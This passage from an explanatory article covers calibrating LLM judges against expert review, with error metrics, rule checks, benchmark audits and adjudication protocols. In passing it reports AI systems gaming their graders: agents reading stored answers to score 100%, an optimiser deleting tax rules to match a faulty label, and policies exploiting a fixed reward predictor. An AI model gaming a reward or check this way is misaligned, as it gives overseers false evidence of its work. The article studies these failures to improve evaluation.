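# Calibrating automated LLM judges against periodic expert review

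## What is an automated judge, and why does it need expert checks?

An automated judge is a program that reads an AI system's output and returns a verdict, which may be pass/fail or a score on a scale. Most automated judges are now large language models that developers have prompted or trained to score another model's output, and these are usually called LLM judges. Developers use the verdicts to compare models, decide whether a model is ready for release, and train new models. The verdicts are cheap and arrive in seconds, but some are wrong, and developers can't tell which from the scores alone. Careful developers therefore pay qualified people to judge a small share of the same outputs, and use those verdicts to estimate how far off the automated judge is.

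Experts check only a small share of outputs because their time is expensive. In *Beyond Consensus*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) needed about 200 person-hours to label feedback from five language models on 366 faulty programs by high-school students. That is a modest benchmark in an easy subject, and every new model would need the same labelling again.

### From output to verdict

*Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a January 2026 guide from Claude developer Anthropic, uses the example of a customer-service agent that has just handled a complaint to show how different graders can be combined. The agent is a language model that can look up orders and issue refunds.

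The output first goes through rule checks, which are deterministic, so the same output always gets the same result. A script checks in the database whether the ticket is closed and the refund recorded, and in the log whether the agent verified the customer's identity and refunded no more than $100. For a coding agent, the equivalent is unit tests, which are small programs that run the new code and compare its results with the expected ones.

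A script of this kind cannot establish whether the agent explained the refund clearly, so an LLM judge grades that part. The judge receives the transcript and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that often carry different weights. The rubric here covers whether the agent showed empathy, explained the resolution clearly and based its answers on the company's actual refund policy. The developer then combines the results, either by requiring every grader to give a pass or by setting a threshold for a weighted total. Anthropic advises running a separate judge for each dimension of the rubric and allowing the answer "Unknown", so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to make up a verdict.

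The developer draws a sample of the scored outputs for experts to review, with physicians judging medical answers and experienced programmers judging code. The experts settle on a verdict, called the reference label, through a procedure called expert adjudication, which covers how to handle disagreements. People who use the reference label treat it as correct for convenience, although it is sometimes wrong. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) explicitly assumes that human disagreement is absent or that a fixed protocol has resolved it. Outputs with both a judge's verdict and a reference label make up the calibration sample.

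Sources disagree about how long experts must stay involved. Anthropic holds that occasional human review is enough once the system is robust, although the same guide recommends frequent comparison with experts when the output is open-ended research. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, criticises a common practice in which a team collects expert ratings on whatever outputs are at hand, computes how often the judge agrees, declares the judge valid and drops the experts. Kim argues that high agreement does not establish that judge and expert are rating the same quality, and that an average can hide wide variation. In one study of empathic communication that Kim cites, agreement between experts and LLMs ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Kim proposes that the judge score every output and experts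 score a planned subsample, with the expert ratings remaining what the study aims to estimate. Kim allows that a one-off check may be enough for low-stakes benchmarking. The objection seems right for clinical monitoring or safety audits, where an undetected error can harm a patient or a user.

### A judge with known errors

Suppose an LLM judge evaluates 10,000 outputs, and experts would accept 6,000 of them if they could read them all.

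| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 5,400 | 600 | 6,000 |
| Unacceptable | 1,600 | 2,400 | 4,000 |
| Total | 7,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |

The developer sees only the bottom row, and reports that 70% of outputs are acceptable. The truth is 60%.

Four numbers describe this judge. Its sensitivity, the share of acceptable outputs that it passes, is 5,400 out of 6,000, or 0.90. Its specificity, the share of unacceptable outputs that it fails, is 2,400 out of 4,000, or 0.60. The false-positive rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it passes, 1,600 out of 4,000, or 0.40; this is always one minus the specificity. Youden's J, a statistic that comes from medical diagnostics, is sensitivity plus specificity minus one:

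J = 0.90 + 0.60 − 1 = 0.50

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes everything has a sensitivity of 1 and a specificity of 0, so its J is 0, the same as for a coin toss. A negative J would mean that the developer could improve the judge by reversing its verdicts.

The judge makes more errors than the ten-point gap suggests. It wrongly passes 1,600 outputs and wrongly fails 600, but these errors partly cancel out, so the 70% figure reflects only 1,000 of the 2,200 errors.

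J also has a direct practical meaning, which Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, derive in two lines. If a share x of a model's outputs is truly acceptable, the judge will pass a share

y = sensitivity × x + false-positive rate × (1 − x)

The false-positive rate adds the same constant to both models' pass rates, so the difference between those pass rates is the true difference multiplied by J. For example, if 60% of the first model's outputs and 70% of the second's are acceptable, the judge passes 70% of the first model's outputs and 0.90 × 0.70 + 0.40 × 0.30 = 75% of the second's. A real improvement of ten points therefore appears as five. With a smaller J, the measured improvement would shrink further and could be too small to distinguish from sampling noise.

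Although this judge seems lenient, it would score some models too low. Lee and colleagues show that an imperfect judge overstates low pass rates and understates high ones. With the error rates in the table, it overstates true pass rates below 80% and understates those above. A model whose outputs were 95% acceptable would score 87.5%, because the judge would see few bad outputs that it could pass by mistake and many good ones that it could wrongly reject.

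Accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is 78% here. It can mislead badly when one kind of output is rare, though people tend to look at it first. Jain and colleagues asked 14 language models to judge feedback on the student programs, where only about 7.5% of the items were invalid. Most of the judges had a sensitivity above 96% and a specificity below 25%. A judge with exactly those two values would be right about 91% of the time on that material, but it would pass three in four of the invalid items and its J would be 0.21. The judge in the table looks rather good by comparison. The models they tested date from 2025 and before. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of them at catching bad feedback and caught 53.5% of it, but it passed only 83.8% of the good feedback.

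The same problem occurs with much newer models. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) includes a check of an LLM judge on 105 responses from models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The judge passed every response as a faithful description of its subject, but human review found three of them inaccurate. The judge therefore matched the human verdict on 102 of 105 responses, which gives an accuracy of 97% and a J of 0. Three inaccurate responses are too few to show whether the judge can detect inaccuracy, since a judge with a specificity of 0.50 would miss all three about one time in eight. The 97% doesn't help settle this because it comes entirely from responses that were accurate.

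Collot and colleagues used simulation to test how the metric used to choose a judge affects which judge is chosen. In each of 100,000 scenarios, they picked one of three judges by its score on a labelled set, then looked at how well it ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, found the best judge 75.2% of the time, compared with 67.5% for plain accuracy. Balanced accuracy equals (J + 1) / 2, so it always ranks judges in the same order as J. A coin toss has a balanced accuracy of 0.5, a perfect judge 1 and the judge in the table 0.75. J is the right criterion for choosing a judge to compare models, but it gives the two error rates equal weight, whatever harm each does. A developer who uses the judge to keep dangerous medical advice away from patients would care far more about the 1,600 mistaken passes than about the 600 mistaken failures.

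### Three uses of the word calibration

People who work on judges use "calibration" for three separate activities, and a method that succeeds at one can leave the others untouched.

One concerns confidence. Many language models can give a confidence level with an answer, and Moore (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, describes a model as well calibrated if it accurately reports the probability that it is correct. When a judge gives verdicts with 80% confidence, 80% of them should be right. Moore's preregistered study found that current models are overconfident on average, especially on difficult tests, and underconfident on easy ones. Those models were answering questions, not judging answers, but *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) treats measuring the confidence of LLM judges as a separate problem from measuring their agreement with humans. The table shows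 why. If the judge there gave every verdict with 78% confidence, its confidence would match its accuracy perfectly, but it would still get 2,200 outputs wrong, and the stated confidence would not help find them.

When Anthropic asks that LLM judges "be closely calibrated with human experts", it uses "calibrated" in a different sense, to mean agreement on individual outputs. The developer finds cases where the judge and the experts disagree, then rewrites the rubric, changes the prompt or replaces the model until there are fewer of them. If this works, the judge's sensitivity and specificity rise. How closely judges already agree with experts seems to depend heavily on the model. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares three judges with physicians on 50 items from HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations. At least three physicians had judged each item. A Gemini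 judge matched the physicians' verdicts 86.5% of the time, 0.8 points below the physician reference, and a DeepSeek judge was 5.6 points below it. Neither gap is statistically distinguishable from zero, but a test with only 50 items could easily miss a moderate deficit. A third judge, Luna, was 24.6 points below the reference, though the 95% interval is wide, from about 5 to 46 points.

Statisticians use "calibration" to mean correcting a total. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) reviews several methods that use a calibration sample to move a reported rate, like the 70% in the table, towards the true 60%. These methods don't change the individual verdicts, so a corrected total can be accurate even when the judge behind it is nearly worthless. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) found this when it audited LLM judges against workers' own ratings in a study of occupations.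 Recalibrating the judges' scores on the workers' labels removed almost all of the average bias, but so did a constant fitted to the same labels without input from any judge.

Subtracting a constant is a poor way to correct the judge's totals. In the worked example, subtracting ten points from the judge's 70% gives the right answer for the first model, but for the second model it turns 75% into 65%, when the true figure is 70%. A correction that works for both models has to use the judge's error rates, which come from outputs that experts have also judged. Periodic expert review supports two kinds of calibration, agreement on single outputs and correction of totals, and both depend on the quality of the expert sample.

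### Essay scoring and learned rewards

Testing companies faced the same problem decades earlier. *Contrasting Automated and Human Scoring of Essays* (Zhang, 2013) reports that more than 655,000 people took the GRE, an American test for admission to graduate school, in 2012 and wrote over 1.3 million essays. Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, had been scoring essays by machine since February 1999, when it began using its e-rater program on the GMAT, the admission test for business schools.

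*IntelliMetric Scoring for AWA Prompts* (Rudner, Garcia and Welch, 2005) describes how the GMAT adopted a later scoring program. Two human readers first scored the essays on each question from 0 to 6, and a third reader resolved any difference of more than one point. Once there were enough hand-scored essays, developers built a scoring model from them, and if the model was acceptable, it replaced one of the two readers. According to Siegert and Gu, in *Assessing the Reliability of GMAT Analytical Writing Assessment*, an essay whose two ratings differed by more than a point still went to a third rater, who had to be human.

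On the GRE, by contrast, the machine checked the human. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine for the GRE* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) explains that each essay received one human score and one e-rater score. If the two agreed closely enough, the human score stood. Otherwise, a second person read the essay and ETS averaged the two human scores, calling in a further reader if those differed by more than a point. The e-rater score never counted toward the result. Under both arrangements a person read every essay, a large difference from an LLM judge, where experts see only a small sample.

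One reason for the caution was a 2001 experiment, recounted by Zhang, in which researchers tried to fool an early version of e-rater. The program gave its highest score to an essay that repeated several paragraphs 37 times, while human raters gave it the lowest possible score. ETS fixed that flaw, but Zhang still judged the technology too immature to be the only scorer on high-stakes tests. Zhang said that using it that way would require a quality-control system to catch aberrant scores before the results go out.

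A model in training can find a scoring program's weaknesses by trial and error over millions of attempts, while a candidate trying to fool an essay-scoring program has to guess at them. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) ran into this problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, while teaching programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots. A person watched pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better clip in each pair. A neural network called the reward predictor learned from these choices to score behaviour, and the policy (the model in training) learned to earn high scores from the predictor. In the normal set-up, the policy kept producing new behaviour while people compared new clips and the predictor kept updating.

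Christiano and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time to see which mattered. In one variant, they collected comparisons only at the beginning of training. The policy then moved on to situations that the early comparisons had not covered, where the predictor captured only part of the true goal, and the results were poor. On Pong, a table-tennis game, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and it repeated the same sequence of moves in endless rallies. They concluded that, in general, human feedback has to be interwoven with training. In the standard set-up, they requested comparisons less often as training went on, with the rate falling by about half after twice as many training steps.

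The Pong result came from collecting no later labels, not from human error. In these tests, a program made the comparisons and always preferred the clip with the higher true game score, so every label was correct when it was collected. The predictor was also a small network trained only on those labels, whereas an LLM judge starts with broad knowledge and may stay accurate for longer on unfamiliar outputs. But a developer who validates an LLM judge once and then trains a policy against it repeats the setup that failed, in which the scorer is fixed while the policy keeps changing. The policy may learn to exploit the judge by producing outputs that the judge passes but experts would reject. If so, the false-positive rate would rise above the table's 0.40, but the developer would still assume the old value.

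## What can rules decide, and what must be left to a judge?

A rule check costs almost nothing to run, and confident writing doesn't affect its result. So developers use rules wherever they can turn a requirement into a test that a program can run. But the test is often narrower than the requirement. A program can confirm that a summary of a drug trial has fewer than 300 words and contains a section on side effects, but it can't check whether the section is any good.

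Format and length tests are the simplest rule checks. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the judge's instructions separate criteria that need no opinion, such as word limits, valid JSON and required sections, from criteria like "write clearly". A program can check a word limit almost perfectly, so the only thing left to ask the experts is whether the limit matters to them.

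### Matching answers, citations and quotations

A program can grade a maths problem by extracting the final answer and comparing it with a stored one. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular matching programs. They used GPT-4o's verdicts as reference labels, having checked them against human judgments on 1,000 examples. When a program accepted an answer, the answer was correct more than 99% of the time. But the programs accepted only 86% of the correct answers on average, and 78% on the hardest maths set. A matching program may fail to match "3 hours" with "180 minutes". In a case from *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025), the correct answer was a list of ten numbers. A model gave all ten in two groups of five, and two of three matching programs rejected its answer.

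Sensitivity also fell as the models became stronger, because stronger models solve harder problems, whose answers take more complicated forms. A sensitivity measured on last year's model may therefore be too high for this year's.

A checking program's results also depend on its settings. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, cites an audit of four configurations of common maths checkers. Given the same set of rewritten but mathematically identical answers, the strictest configuration accepted 53.8% and the most tolerant accepted 95.2%. The audit also found a checking procedure that accepted answers off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more. A deterministic check repeats an error like this every time the same case comes up.

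*Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026), a proposal for screening student dissertations, first checks whether the cited work exists, then whether the authors, year and venue match, and finally whether the passage supports the claim. The second check is needed because a real identifier can appear beside an unrelated title or author list (*CiteCheck*, 2026). A program can do the first two checks by looking up the work in a database, but the proposal leaves the third to an LLM or an examiner, who checks a sample of the citations.

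Even looking up citations in a database produces mistakes. *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?* (2026) searched two scholarly databases and compared the results with human labels on 100 citations. The labels confirmed 97% of the "existing" verdicts and 88% of the "fabricated" ones, but only 43% of the "unresolved" ones. Unresolved citations include both real papers whose records are incomplete and invented papers that partly resemble something else. A developer who treated every unresolved citation as fabricated would penalise some answers for citing real papers.

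Quotations raise a similar difficulty, since an exact match fails if the writer shortens the passage. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes a contract-review system with a looser test, which passed an extract if the words it shared with the reference passage made up at least half of all the words in the two combined. If a reviewer marked a 40-word clause and the system quoted only the 15 words that mattered, the overlap would be 15/40, or 37.5%, and the extract would fail. Wahi found that the test failed extracts of this kind that human readers considered correct.

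### What unit tests miss

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a description of the problem and the code from before the fix, but not the tests. Its change passes if it makes the failing tests succeed without breaking tests of unrelated functions. OpenAI assembled the set in 2024 by having three engineers review each of 1,699 problems and removing those with unfair tests or vague descriptions.

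That screening missed many flawed problems. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of one implementation. In another 18.8%, they checked for functions that the description didn't specify, and another 5.1% had other flaws. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the description doesn't mention, so a correct fix that uses any other name fails.

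The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which were ones that a strong model often failed. It amounts to 82 flawed problems, or at least 16% of the benchmark's 500. The audit didn't look for bad fixes that pass the tests. OpenAI did find that some passes reflected memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible, and in one of them its reasoning included details from release notes about the parameter that the tests required.

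OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, which estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 tasks are broken. This time the reviewers also looked for tests that let incomplete fixes pass. For 9.4% of the tasks, this was the issue engineers chose most often. The figure was 4.1% for a pipeline of AI agents in which a researcher made the final decision.

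For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research group that measures what AI agents can do, asked four project maintainers to review 296 AI-written patches, 265 of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They would have rejected roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. METR based that adjustment on the original human fixes, of which the maintainers accepted only 68%, although the projects had merged them all. Some rejections were about style, which the tests don't cover, but others were for code that didn't solve the problem or broke something else. The patches came from models released up to late 2025, and newer models may do better.

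The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found a wrongly rejected patch for only one problem. This result can be reconciled with OpenAI's 59.4%, because OpenAI counted a problem as flawed if its tests could reject a correct fix, while METR asked whether particular failed patches were any good. An unfair test can also reject bad patches, so a problem could be flawed by OpenAI's measure even if METR found no wrongly rejected patch for it.

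### Combining a rule with a judge

A rule can screen outputs first, so that the judge scores only those that pass. This avoids judging outputs that are bound to fail. *RecurSE* (2026), where the outputs are themselves a judge's verdicts, gives a score of zero to any output in which a program can't find exactly one yes or no for each criterion.

A veto cancels a score after the judge has given it. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by 1 or 0 for each hard constraint, so an answer that scores 0.8 but breaks one constraint gets 0.

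The rule can also be one weighted item in the rubric. *Skill-Use* (2026) gives central requirements a weight of 1.0 and minor details 0.25. With weighting, an output can fail the rule and still pass. For example, if a citation check carries a quarter of the total weight and the pass mark is 0.7, an answer with an invented source can score 0.75. Weighting works for preferences, but a requirement that nothing else can make up for needs a gate or a veto.

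For pass/fail verdicts, a gate and a veto give the same result, because an output has to satisfy both the rule and the judge. The judge in the worked example has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a false-positive rate of 0.40. Suppose the developer adds a citation check that passes 90% of acceptable outputs and 50% of unacceptable ones, since half of the bad answers have sound citations and are wrong for other reasons. Suppose also that the two checks err independently: among acceptable outputs, the judge is no more likely to fail one that the rule fails, and the same holds among unacceptable outputs. The rates then multiply:

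sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81

false-positive rate = 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.20

| | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | J | Share passed (truth: 60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 70.0% |
| Rule alone | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 74.0% |
| Both must pass | 0.81 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 56.6% |
| Either is enough | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 87.4% |

The gate halves mistaken passes, from 1,600 to 800, but nearly doubles mistaken failures, from 600 to 1,140. J rises to 0.61 even though the rule is a worse check than the judge. With this judge, a gate raises J only if the rule fails unacceptable outputs at more than 0.90/0.40 = 2.25 times the rate at which it fails acceptable ones. Here the ratio is five. If the citation check wrongly failed 25% of acceptable outputs, the ratio would be two and J would drop to 0.475.

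The gain also depends on the rule and the judge making errors independently. If the rule passed every bad output that the judge wrongly accepted, the gate would leave the false-positive rate at 0.40 and still reduce sensitivity, giving a J of 0.41.

*CXBench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested customer-service agents in regulated industries and required each run to pass both a set of rules and an LLM judge. The rules checked matters such as the order of steps, and the judge looked for problems such as misleading promises. Among 582 runs that achieved the right business result, the judge rejected 428, the rules rejected 137, and 99 failed both. If the rejections were unrelated, about 101 runs (428 × 137 / 582) would have failed both. The rules and the judge therefore seem to catch largely different violations, although the rules rejected only 38 runs that the judge had passed. These counts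 don't establish that their errors are independent, which would take reference labels for the same runs. An expert reviewed 120 runs while the team was developing the judge, and would have failed 10 of the 33 that the judge passed.

Some developers do the opposite and use the judge for appeals. The judge reviews only what the rule rejected, so an output passes if either check accepts it. In *SearchArt* (2026), a judge takes over when the rule is inconclusive, for example because an answer is a paraphrase or in another language. Huang and colleagues found that appeals raised the sensitivity of answer matching by about three points, while over 98% of accepted answers were still correct.

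Appeals need a judge that rarely accepts wrong answers. On one set of maths problems in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a rule check wrongly rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, which gives a J of about 0.90. An LLM judge wrongly rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of 0.50. If their errors were independent, sending every answer the rule rejected to that judge would reduce J from 0.90 to about 0.65. Appeals can still help to estimate how often the rule is wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) uses an LLM's verdicts on rejected answers for this purpose and keeps the rule as the main score.

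### Should a rule always overrule the judge?

Wahi argues that a mechanical rejection should override an LLM's approval, and never the reverse. He bases this on running systems in which one LLM repeatedly rewrote another's instructions and kept the version with the best score, which often came from an LLM judge. Wahi used ten test suites, nine of legal and commercial documents and one of code, and reports eleven kinds of failure in four classes, though the list has twelve entries.

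One class of failure is judge bias. A judge gave 4 out of 5 to a code library that contained live passwords and silently discarded every error, and it described the error handling as defensive. Another class is wrong reference labels. A data-loading bug had marked a contract without the required tax clauses as compliant, so the optimiser deleted the tax rules from the instructions to match the label. Wahi also describes reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing the task. Agents found stored answers and scored 100% on 47 contract cases, compared with 68.1% once they had no access to files.

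Faults in the scoring software, the remaining class, also count against rules. An optimiser replaced a judge's entire rubric with a placeholder, and the judge returned text without scores. The software then filled in a 3 for every score. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the judge's usual scores, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92 points, and an automatic selection rule chose the broken prompt.

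In Wahi's current system, mechanical checks limit the number of edits and new examples, scan for instructions to read files or run commands, and confirm that a program can still parse the prompt. An LLM reviewer sees only the changes that pass. The system then applies each approved change, reruns the tests and reverses the change if the pass rate falls. Wahi counts 13 rejections and reversals in about 50 rounds. In six of them, the reviewer had approved a change that made performance worse, in one case cutting a pass rate from 88.9% to 33.3%. Two others happened because the optimiser's instructions allowed three new examples but the check allowed only one.

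This is good evidence against giving an LLM reviewer the final say, but weaker evidence for giving it to rules. For the free-form contract suites, an LLM judge produces the pass rate that determines whether a change is kept. Wahi also doesn't report a comparison with a system that lacked the guardrails. A mechanical veto makes sense when a program can test the exact requirement, such as a ban on opening the answer file. It makes less sense when the check is a unit test that may require an arbitrary function name, and OpenAI's audit suggests that such tests are common among the problems that models keep failing.

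Wahi also tried to improve a judge of code quality. After being tuned on 15 directories of code, the judge matched the reference score exactly on 80% of them, but on only 51.9% of all 54 directories in the suite. Wahi attributes the gap to overfitting. However, senior engineers had scored only 15 of the 54 directories, and a model tuned to their scores had labelled the other 39, so part of the gap may be disagreement between two models. Either way, the developer can't rely on the 80%, because it was measured on the same directories used to tune the judge.

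Across six rounds on the full suite, rewriting the rubric never raised agreement above the initial 46.3%. In a single run, having the judge write its reasons before its score raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%, a gain of five directories.

### Rule verdicts that experts should sample

For answer matching, experts should concentrate on rejected answers, especially those from the newest models, because the passes are rarely wrong. For unit tests, they should review passes, since maintainers rejected so many of them, and also failures on problems that almost every model fails. A person should check citations that can't be resolved, as well as those that exist and support an answer's main claims. Word limits and JSON tests need very little expert time, but the developer should log every time the software fills in a default score.

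Outputs that fail a gate never reach the judge, so a calibration sample drawn only from judged outputs can't show which ones the gate wrongly rejected. In the worked example, the citation check stops 2,600 outputs, of which 600 are acceptable. Of the 7,400 that reach the judge, 5,400 are acceptable. Even if the experts corrected all the judge's errors, the developer would report that 54% of the 10,000 outputs are acceptable, when the true figure is 60%. Experts therefore need to review some of the gate's rejections too. The developer should also run the judge on those rejections, because checking whether the rule and the judge err independently requires both verdicts and a reference label for each output.

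## How do experts reach a verdict that can serve as a reference?

Developers measure a judge against reference labels, so mistakes in the labels count against the judge. Suppose that in the worked example the experts get 10% of outputs wrong, whatever the judge's verdict. They would then call 5,800 outputs acceptable, including 400 that are not. Against those labels, the judge's sensitivity would be 0.87 instead of 0.90, its specificity 0.53 instead of 0.60, and its J 0.39 instead of 0.50. Even a perfect judge would have a J of only 0.79. The experts' error rate therefore limits how well any judge can score, and an adjudication protocol is meant to keep that rate low.

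### An adjudication protocol

The developer starts by writing down the criteria. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer writing in the Hindustan Times, gives the example of a chatbot that explains who qualifies for a government scheme but leaves out the application deadline. One reviewer passes the answer because the rules are accurate, and another fails it because a citizen who followed it would miss the deadline. Someone has to decide whether the answer must include the deadline, because adding reviewers wouldn't settle the disagreement.

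Criteria need checking even when physicians wrote them. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 conversations from HealthBench to the Japanese health system, and more than a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original rubrics. In a case about postpartum depression, a response could lose 10 points and gain 7 for the same advice about splitting or skipping doses. Another criterion was incomplete and read only "Uses heavily technical terms like."

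In a training round, the experts then rate the same few outputs, compare their ratings and clarify any criteria they interpreted differently. Hisada and colleagues tested their guidelines on a few cases and excluded them from the final benchmark. This is sensible because people who have already discussed a case will agree on it more than they would on a new one.

A training round can also supply check questions. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 15 people label 19 excerpts from conversations about vaccines. The researchers picked four questions on which 13 or 14 of the 15 agreed, and used them to test whether later workers understood the task.

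In the main round, at least two experts rate each output without seeing each other's ratings or the judge's score. The developer decides beforehand what counts as a disagreement. For a pass/fail verdict, any difference counts, but numerical scores need a tolerance, such as the one point that the GMAT allowed between essay readers. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) allowed a 5% difference for most medical measurements and one point for whole-number scores below 20. A one-point tolerance can hide an important disagreement if doctors treat a patient with a score of 2 differently from one with a score of 1.

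The experts settle disagreements through discussion or by bringing in a third expert, and the developer records the original ratings, the reason for each final label and any case that stays unresolved. Published work often lacks this record. Tallam cites an analysis of 284 papers on long-form text generation, which found that more than half didn't report how much their reviewers agreed and less than a third explained how they resolved disagreements.

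### Votes, discussion and senior adjudicators

A majority vote is quick and needs no meeting. If three physicians are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the majority is right about 94% of the time. But physicians who misread the same vague criterion will make the same mistake, and a vote can't correct that. A vote also discards the physicians' reasons, even though the one who is outvoted may be the only one who noticed a dangerous drug interaction.

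In a discussion, that physician can tell the others. Discussion also shows why reviewers disagreed, and Tallam argues that the reason should determine what happens next: a reviewer who overlooked a date should correct the rating, but if the rubric never mentioned the deadline, the developer should change the rubric and recheck earlier outputs. However, discussion takes more time, and the reviewers' judgments are no longer independent. The most senior or most confident person may win the argument without being right, and the final label will look unanimous unless the developer has kept the original ratings.

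A senior adjudicator reads only the disputed outputs, which saves money and keeps the standard consistent. If two physicians are each right 85% of the time, about one output in four needs a third reading. If the adjudicator gives a pass/fail verdict without seeing the first two, the result is the same as a majority vote among three, but takes about 2.25 readings per output instead of three. However, every disputed verdict depends on the adjudicator's habits, and outputs that both physicians got wrong never reach the adjudicator.

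These methods work well in sequence. Experts can rate independently, discuss only their disagreements, and leave any they can't resolve to a senior colleague. But the company, rather than the experts, has to settle disagreements about policy, such as whether a customer-service agent should offer a refund immediately or try to fix the problem first.

### How closely do two physicians agree?

For each case in JHealthBench-L, two physicians who had not edited it judged whether one model's response met each criterion. A group of the benchmark's creators, centred on its physicians, then reviewed and settled the disagreements. The reference set has 77 cases and 997 criteria. The two physicians had agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that both read in identical wording, with a balanced F1 of 0.756.

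F1 combines two shares, precision and recall. In the worked example, the judge passes 7,000 outputs, of which 5,400 are acceptable, so its precision is 0.77. Recall is another name for sensitivity, which is 0.90 for this judge. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This gives 0.83, and it would be low if either share were low. The same calculation for the unacceptable outputs gives 0.69. Balanced F1 is the average of the two, or 0.76. Swapping the raters exchanges precision and recall but leaves F1 unchanged, so F1 also works for two physicians when neither is the reference. The physicians in this study agreed with each other about as well as the mediocre judge in the worked example agrees with its reference labels.

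The disagreements didn't average out over a whole response either. The two physicians' scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is full marks. Yet both physicians had approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes, so experts can evidently accept a criterion and still apply it differently.

Hisada and colleagues also tested nine configurations of LLM judges against the settled labels, and all nine scored above 0.756. The comparison with the physicians is unfair, so these scores don't show that the judges were better.

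| Comparison | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|
| One physician with the other | 0.756 |
| Best LLM judge with the settled labels | 0.851 |
| First physician with the settled labels | 0.858 |
| Second physician with the settled labels | 0.898 |

When two physicians disagree about a yes/no question, the settled label matches one of them. They disagreed on 24.4% of the criteria, so on average each physician was overruled on about 12% and matched the settled labels on about 88%. The best judge, an open model called Qwen3.8-27B, is slightly below both physicians on this measure, but the physicians have an advantage because their own ratings helped produce the labels.

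A fairer test compares the judge with individual physicians before anyone settles their disagreements. Hisada and colleagues report such a test on the English HealthBench data for 52 of the same cases. The judges scored 0.667 to 0.674 against individual physicians, while the physicians scored 0.728 against each other. This evidence is indirect because the physicians and the language were different, but it suggests that the judges had not surpassed the physicians.

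### When physicians recheck existing labels

MedCalc-Bench tests whether a model can calculate a medical score from a patient's notes. To create its reference labels, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts from the notes, and a script for each type of score did the calculation. Ye and colleagues had five runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro recalculate each of the 1,047 test labels without seeing the original, and generally kept an answer only if four runs agreed. This produced 887 new labels, of which 286 differed from the original by more than 5% or marked the score as impossible to calculate from the notes.

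Three physicians then worked through 50 of the most contested items, with one physician assigned to each item. They usually did the calculation from scratch, without seeing either label. The original label matched the physician's answer on 10 of the 50 items, and the recalculated label matched on 37. Among the errors the audit found, GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a script counted part of a coma score twice, and a question asked for a high blood sugar correction in a patient whose blood sugar was low.

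Ye and colleagues chose these items because their labels were contested, so the 20% doesn't describe the whole benchmark. They estimate that at least 27% of the original test labels are wrong or impossible to calculate, but this counts every contested label as an error. The physicians agreed with the original label on a fifth of the 50 contested items they checked. If those 50 are typical of all 286 contested items, about 229 original labels are wrong, or 22% of the benchmark. Any errors among the uncontested items, which no physician checked, would add to that total. A second physician might also have disagreed with some of the 50 answers.

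Wrong labels matter even more when developers train on them. Ye and colleagues trained two copies of a small model, one rewarded for matching the original labels and the other for matching the recalculated ones. Late in training, the copy trained on the recalculated labels was right on 51.9% of the 50 items, compared with 38.4% for the other copy. Part of that gap comes from the choice of items, since the two sets of labels differ most on these 50. On three other medical tests, the advantage was about one point.

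### Experts who see the machine's answer

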